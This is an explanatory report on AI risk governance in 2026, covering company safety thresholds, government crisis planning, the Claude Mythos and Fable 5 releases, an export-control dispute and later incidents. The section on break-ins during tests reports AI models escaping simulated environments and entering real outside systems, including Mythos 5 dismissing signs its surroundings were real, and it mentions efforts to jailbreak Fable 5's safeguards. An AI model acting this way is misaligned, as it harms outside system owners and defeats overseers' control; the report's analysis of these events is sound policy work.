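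In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund argue that the new policy makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they never thought the company was likely to keep its promise to pause, and the old policy already let it weaken its safeguards if a competitor did without them. The promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They conclude that it is better to be honest about such limits than to retain a promise the company would break. That is a fair defence of Anthropic's candour, but it also means that a company is least likely to act on a voluntary trigger when doing so would be most expensive.

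### Why companies' thresholds differ

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared three companies' thresholds for hacking:

- *OpenAI* looks at what a model can do. Its "High" level includes automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.
- *Google DeepMind* looks at the result. Its threshold is enough help with major attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".
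- *Anthropic* had no threshold for hacking in its February 2026 policy. An earlier version had listed the danger but left the threshold undecided.

The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. The companies also rely on private tests, so outsiders often can't check whether a model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability, it apparently relied more on its own judgement than on a published threshold.

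Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum based on expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year (*N*) by the chance of success (*P*) and the average damage (*h*):

expected harm = N × P × h

Suppose criminals make 100,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $2 billion a year. If a new model raises the attempts to 150,000 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $4.5 billion, so the model adds $2.5 billion. If giving access only to trusted customers cut that added harm by 90%, it would fall to $250 million. If the limit on added harm were $1 billion, the company could release the model to those customers but not to the public.

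The formula makes companies' thresholds comparable, but its inputs are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for worldwide cybercrime, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and describe their other values as illustrative. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set a number.

A common threshold would also leave the government's role undecided. Someone would still have to verify that a model had crossed it and have the legal power and staff to respond.

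### Planning for what a government must be able to do

Mengesha and colleagues start with how officials would respond to a threat. For example, officials can ask who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers, which agency would take charge, and whether that agency could order the cloud company to shut the computers down. They don't need to know how likely the scenario is to answer these questions.

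The method draws on robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed for problems where experts can't agree on probabilities. An analyst tests each plan against many possible futures, finds where it fails, improves it and tries again. The aim is a plan that works acceptably in most of them, even if another plan would be better in the likeliest one. In this invented example, the figures are the damage in billions of pounds:

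| Plan | Engineered disease | Cyberattack | AI system out of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team of disease specialists | 20 | 90 | 90 |
| General crisis team | 40 | 40 | 50 |

A minister who was sure the next crisis would be a disease would choose the specialists. But if the other two crises are as likely as each other, the specialists are better on average only when the chance of a disease is above about 69%.

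Mengesha and colleagues apply this thinking to AI in three steps:

1. *Scenarios.* They collected 28 scenarios involving loss of control, concentration of power, biological weapons and cyberattacks. To get a varied set, they combined opposites, such as whether somebody intends the harm or not.
2. *Ratings.* They listed 65 things a government might need to do, such as containing a model that is already in use. For each scenario, raters judge whether the capability is relevant, whether officials could improvise it in time and whether anything could replace it. They then score how well it would work and how much harm it would do to others.
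3. *Decision rules.* A government chooses what matters most to it. A "no-regret" rule favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without serious side effects. A worst-case rule counts only the most severe scenarios.

The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most ranking rules. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a model in use qualified in 32%. Officials could not improvise most of the capabilities in time, and some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once.

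The results are too thin to guide spending, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. The team made the ratings itself and assumed a generally competent government. Counting how many scenarios a capability helps in also favors broad capabilities such as coordination. The choice of scenarios can also skew the results. American emergency planners once used 15 scenarios to list the capabilities they needed, and 12 of them concerned terrorism.

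The method also doesn't show when to invest, so a government would still need triggers for investment. But the recommendation to name a lead institution now for each kind of AI crisis is cheap and doesn't depend on the ratings. Britain tested all 23 of its national response capabilities in 2026, yet Mengesha and colleagues found no body responsible for working out which ones an AI crisis would require.

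### Connecting intelligence agencies with AI developers

AI companies can see how people misuse their models, while intelligence agencies know more about which hostile groups are trying to build weapons. Neither can easily share what it knows with the other. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the American defence agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, proposes a permanent "AI Threat Fusion Center" to connect them. It would concentrate on chemical, biological and nuclear threats, starting with biology. Its staff would combine companies' reports with secret intelligence, test models using both, and pass warnings between the companies and the agencies.

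Some channels for warnings already exist. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* describes an industry system for sharing information about threats. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* reports that the Treasury is setting up a clearinghouse for software flaws under Executive Order 14409. Hersman's centre would add the secure computers, buildings and legal authority to handle secrets.

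Hersman gives no budget, but the proposal has several other costs:

- *Staff.* Security clearances are slow and generally limited to American citizens, while AI companies employ many foreigners. Hersman therefore expects a small cleared core, with less secret versions of reports for everyone else.
- *Legal risk.* A company that shares details of how its model could help make a weapon may break export-control laws, so silence is safer. Competitors that pool information may also face antitrust complaints. Congress might have to grant exemptions.
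- *Weaker enforcement.* To win companies' trust, Hersman would bar officials from using shared threat data to punish them. The government could then learn of a serious danger through the centre and be unable to use that evidence against the company responsible.
- *Privacy.* Companies would report suspicious prompts and patterns of use. Hersman would exclude identifiable user logs and keep the centre out of domestic law enforcement, but somebody would have to check that it obeyed.

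*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) suggests options that could start on a smaller scale, such as regular government interviews with developers' employees and a hotline staffed by AI security experts. It also calls for regular emergency drills and for resident inspectors inside the companies, as at nuclear plants. Any of these would require people who understand the models, most of whom work outside government. *Building AI surge capacity* (Institute for Law & AI, 2025) finds that, under existing hiring and clearance rules, the government could not bring them in quickly enough during a crisis.

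Hersman's model is the National Counterterrorism Center, which the United States created after 11 September to bring intelligence together. But putting information in one place is evidently not enough. In November 2009 a Nigerian banker told the American embassy that he feared extremists in Yemen had recruited his son. The centre received the report, and American agencies had other intelligence about a plot from Yemen, but analysts didn't connect them. On Christmas Day the son tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit, and only a faulty bomb and passengers who acted quickly prevented a disaster.

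Easterly's proposal more directly addresses who must act. She wants a council of AI companies and security officials to meet every week, write down the most dangerous plausible explanation of recent signs, and recommend what to do if it is true. She says this needs no new agency or law. The assessment would go to one senior White House official with the authority to order more tests or convene an emergency response. That official could still make the wrong decision, but it would be clear who was responsible for responding to the warning.

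## What happened in 2026, when tests revealed a dangerous AI ability before an attack did?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release it to the public. Its staff had spent several weeks using the model to look for flaws in widely used software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security. That flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

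Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and doubted that all of them would be careful. It therefore launched Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. It gave access to the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million worth of free use.

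No law required Anthropic to hold the model back. The company acted on its own test results, before any known attack had involved a model this capable. But the danger was already known in a milder form. Five months earlier, Anthropic had reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state were using Claude for most of the work in a spying campaign.

### How large was the jump?

Some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating, so the research group Epoch AI gathered the public evidence. Its paper *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes two steps an attacker must complete, finding a flaw and writing an exploit, which is the code that uses the flaw to break in.

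For exploits, Epoch AI combined the results of about 15 tests into a single index. Scores had risen along a fairly straight line since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% confidence interval 3–13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1–5 months).

Part of the disagreement came from confusion over versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early version that was only about as good as GPT-5.5, while the version partners received in April was much better. UK AISI first reported that the model could not complete a simulated attack on industrial control systems, but Epoch AI notes that the April version has since completed the attack in three of ten attempts. Officials who read only the first results would have underestimated the model's abilities.

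It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws on public record at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But there was also far more money for the search, much of it from Anthropic, so older models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model worked better than earlier AI tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in this work were that it made fewer false reports and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

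The clearest improvement was in writing exploits, a skill that attackers need more than defenders do. Defenders can repair a flaw without writing an exploit for it, although they also use exploits to check that a reported flaw is real.

### What did the NSA's tests find?

At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) had told him that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. People soon shared the remark online as proof that the NSA had confirmed a breach.

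The claim rests on Warner's account of what General Joshua Rudd, who runs the NSA, had told him, and the agency had not confirmed it. The hearing's official page, the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses, from a trade association and three research institutes, and Rudd is not among them.

Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, reports a more modest version from an unnamed American official. Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested the model together on highly sensitive government systems as part of Project Glasswing. The model found some flaws within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them that quickly. The tests presumably used Mythos Preview, since Anthropic had released its successor only two days before the hearing.

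SAN's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that Shashank Joshi, who had quoted the remark in The Economist, later said it would be a mistake to read it literally. He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions. More than 100 security experts wrote to the government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

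Both sides had policy goals that may have shaped their choice of words. The experts wanted the government to lift restrictions on tools like those they used at work, and Warner wanted compulsory testing. In the longest available quotation, published in Virtual Uncle's *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America*, he thanked God that the developer was Anthropic and warned against relying on voluntary tests when the next company might be less ethical. The week before, according to FedScoop, he had told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a purely voluntary system would put banks at risk.

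The unnamed official's account is the most believable because it is specific and explains how Warner's stronger claim could have arisen. Finding flaws in classified systems within hours is still serious, even if nobody broke in.

### An order cancelled and then signed

The White House had begun preparing a response well before Warner spoke. It invited the heads of the big AI companies to watch the president sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May, but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some were already flying to Washington, according to Lawfare. President Trump said he disliked parts of the order and thought it "could have been a blocker" (Seddiq, 2026, *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked*).

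The draft let companies share models with the government for up to 90 days before release. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that companies broadly supported testing, but that there were questions about whether the arrangement would stop them from giving models to allied countries to test. SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026), relaying a Politico report, names Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks as opponents and OpenAI as a supporter.

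Trump signed a voluntary version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It cut the maximum early-access period from 90 days to 30. The evidence about AI hacking had hardly changed in the 12 days since the cancelled ceremony. Officials drafted the order because of what new models could do, and they probably weakened it because of lobbying. On 5 June Trump issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which Hersman mentions alongside several proposals for government and industry to share more information about AI threats.

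### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released two more models, which people have often confused with the one it announced in April.

| Model | Announced | Who could use it at first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | About 50 organisations in Project Glasswing |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | Organisations that Anthropic approved |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | The public, with safeguards that block dangerous requests |

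Mythos 5 was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. In one set of simulated attacks, it succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 29% for Mythos Preview. Fable 5 was a limited version of Mythos 5, so the public's protection depended on how well its safeguards worked.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company could not tell foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone.

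The letter gave no details of the danger. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers could get around the model's safeguards and access its full hacking ability. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised such concerns with the White House.

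Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, would not confirm or deny that report when he testified to a House committee in July. He denied that the letter was based on a phone call and said the government had evaluated the risk of letting the model spread (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the government's testing centre. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to.

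Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* disputes that there was a serious danger. The company had received only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. In the weeks before the release, the American government, UK AISI and private testers had helped attack the safeguards for thousands of hours. None had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic said recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop almost all new releases, because no developer can prevent every such jailbreak. But it agreed that the government should be able to block an unsafe model through a fair and transparent process set out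 in law.

The two sides therefore disagreed more about whether Fable 5's weakness justified a recall than about whether it existed. A trigger could have settled that question beforehand, for example by distinguishing narrow jailbreaks from universal ones. The June order gave officials 60 days to set up their testing arrangements, and Lutnick's letter arrived on the tenth day.

Some observers also wondered whether the government was punishing Anthropic. According to the R Street Institute, Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models after it refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says it is unclear why the government singled out Anthropic's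 models, and that public guidance from the Commerce Department could end the speculation. The earlier dispute doesn't prove that the order was meant as punishment, but it made the order harder to trust without an explanation.

### Is using an AI model an export?

Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Lutnick's letter treated the use of a model in much the same way. But someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat that as a release of technology. Mayer Brown adds that the department said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote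 access, which suggests that its sponsors think the department lacks that power now.

Commerce could reply that foreign companies copy American models by asking them huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. The Harvard essay considers this reply weak because the same rules do not treat handing over a finished program as a release, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

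The letter relied on two legal grounds. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, yet the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. Mayer Brown accepts that worries about foreign spies had some basis, given what the models could do. According to an essay in Lawfare, written before the letter became public, there was at least a plausible legal framework for it. Private letters of this kind are also fairly common for chip exports to China. The whole order depended on the claim that access to the models counts as an export, which was probably the government's weakest.

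An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June, after Fable 5 had been offline for 18 days, he withdrew the controls on both models.

On 26 June another developer said it was releasing its newest models to a small group of trusted partners first, at the government's request. So the voluntary system was working, in a rough form, less than four weeks after Trump signed the order. Fear of another letter may have helped. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company cooperate, he answered that companies now knew there were "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". R Street argues that the letter amounted to the compulsory clearance the order had ruled out.

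A demonstration, rather than any harm, had prompted the letter. The same is true of the warning on 22 June that AI would transform hacking within months. It came from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. At the time, the American government was still barring citizens of the other four countries from two of the strongest tools for finding flaws.

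### The break-ins during tests

From July the government had real incidents to consider. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped their test environment, and the UN's scientific panel later studied a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Anthropic began checking its own test records on 23 July. Between 30 July and 9 September it disclosed four cases in which Claude models had entered real outside systems.

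Anthropic explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and continued their tasks. Anthropic judged this reckless but found no attempt to hide it. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had done something similar, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

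Anthropic's earliest incident took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat. The letter says nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests that the company's own systems would have caught the break-ins. It also points out that Mythos 5 had recognised that one of its actions would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then concluded that they weren't real.

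Anthropic started looking only after a competitor admitted to a failure, which is a good argument for sharing near misses as airlines do. Tests did reveal the danger before anyone suffered a deliberate attack by people using models like Mythos. But in April, the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, one of its models got into a real system during a test, and no government could respond because nobody had noticed.

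### Did the break-ins lead to the White House Accord?

On 29 September, Trump announced that he and the leaders of several AI companies had signed an accord to "self-police" the technology, including through internal and external reviews, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), describes this White House Accord on Super Intelligence as a set of voluntary commitments.

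Trump's AI task force set the first deadlines on 3 December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors could start work a month before they have an agreed standard to check against.

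The break-ins are a plausible reason for the Accord. Trump announced it less than three weeks after Anthropic's last disclosure, and its terms suit the problem, since an outside auditor might have noticed in April what Anthropic missed until July. The June order would not have helped much, because it concerns what models can do and who gets them before release, whereas these failures happened during the companies' own tests.

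The incidents probably made an agreement easier to reach, but timing alone can't show that they caused it, and other explanations fit too. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that officials circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory organisation for developers of the most advanced models. Some in the administration evidently supported self-regulation even without a break-in. After the dispute over Fable 5, companies also had a reason to prefer regular reviews to sudden letters. The December deadlines need no separate explanation, because a promise to hold reviews requires dates.

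If the incidents did matter, they fit the pattern of earlier disasters only loosely. The break-ins led to promises that the companies can withdraw, not to a new law.

### What did early detection gain?

Early detection gave defenders time. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. In October Anthropic replaced the emergency arrangement with a regular scheme in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access.

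The planned release of Kimi K3, the Chinese model that took over UK AISI's simulated company network once in ten attempts, gives a rough measure of defenders' head start. Moonshot planned to publish its weights on 27 July, 111 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 was weaker than Mythos Preview, so defenders had more than 15 weeks before anyone could download a model as strong as Mythos Preview.

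It is harder to say how much of that time they used well. By late May, open-source maintainers had patched only about 6% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Nobody can measure how many attacks the restriction prevented, either. GPT-5.5, which did nearly as well on some of the same tests, went on general release without causing a catastrophe. As with Y2K, the lack of a catastrophe that summer could mean that the precaution worked or that the danger was exaggerated.

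The government gained less from the warning than the partners did. It had nearly ten weeks between the April announcement and Lutnick's letter, and Anthropic was already discussing the model with officials in April. In that time, officials could have agreed with developers on what would justify a recall, who would decide, what evidence the company would see and how it could appeal. Hersman calls what happened instead a "pickup game", in which government and industry made up the rules as they went along. American and foreign defenders lost access to two useful models for up to 18 days, and companies learned that an order could arrive on a Friday evening without stated reasons.

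This revealed that a procedure was missing and did fairly little harm. Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled or rented, so it could switch them off within hours and on again when the dispute ended. It couldn't have switched them off if the weights had been public.

### Why a biological warning would be harder

The next warning of this kind may concern biology. Hersman notes that by 2025 a frontier model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, though the test measures knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. She expects a period when models approach the danger level while companies and officials share little information about it.

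Several things that helped in 2026 would be missing if the threat were engineered germs. Cyberattacks happen every day, so analysts know who carries them out, how they work and roughly what they cost. Attacks with engineered germs are so rare that analysts have almost no record to compare a test result with. Governments also keep secret much of what they know about groups that want such weapons.

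Results are also much easier to check in hacking than in biology. When Mythos Preview reported a flaw in OpenBSD, the maintainers could confirm it on an ordinary computer and release a fix. If a model described a way to make a virus more dangerous, testers could not safely try it, and a correct answer might look much like a wrong one. Even a confirmed danger might have no quick remedy, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best.

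A restricted release would also achieve less in biology. Project Glasswing worked because the organisations that own the vulnerable software could use the model to repair it. Biologists could use a restricted model to work on vaccines, treatments and better tests for outbreaks, but they have no equivalent of a software update that they could send to everyone. An early warning would mainly give governments and companies a chance to keep the ability away from attackers, so they would need to agree beforehand on who may use such a model and what evidence is enough to withdraw it.
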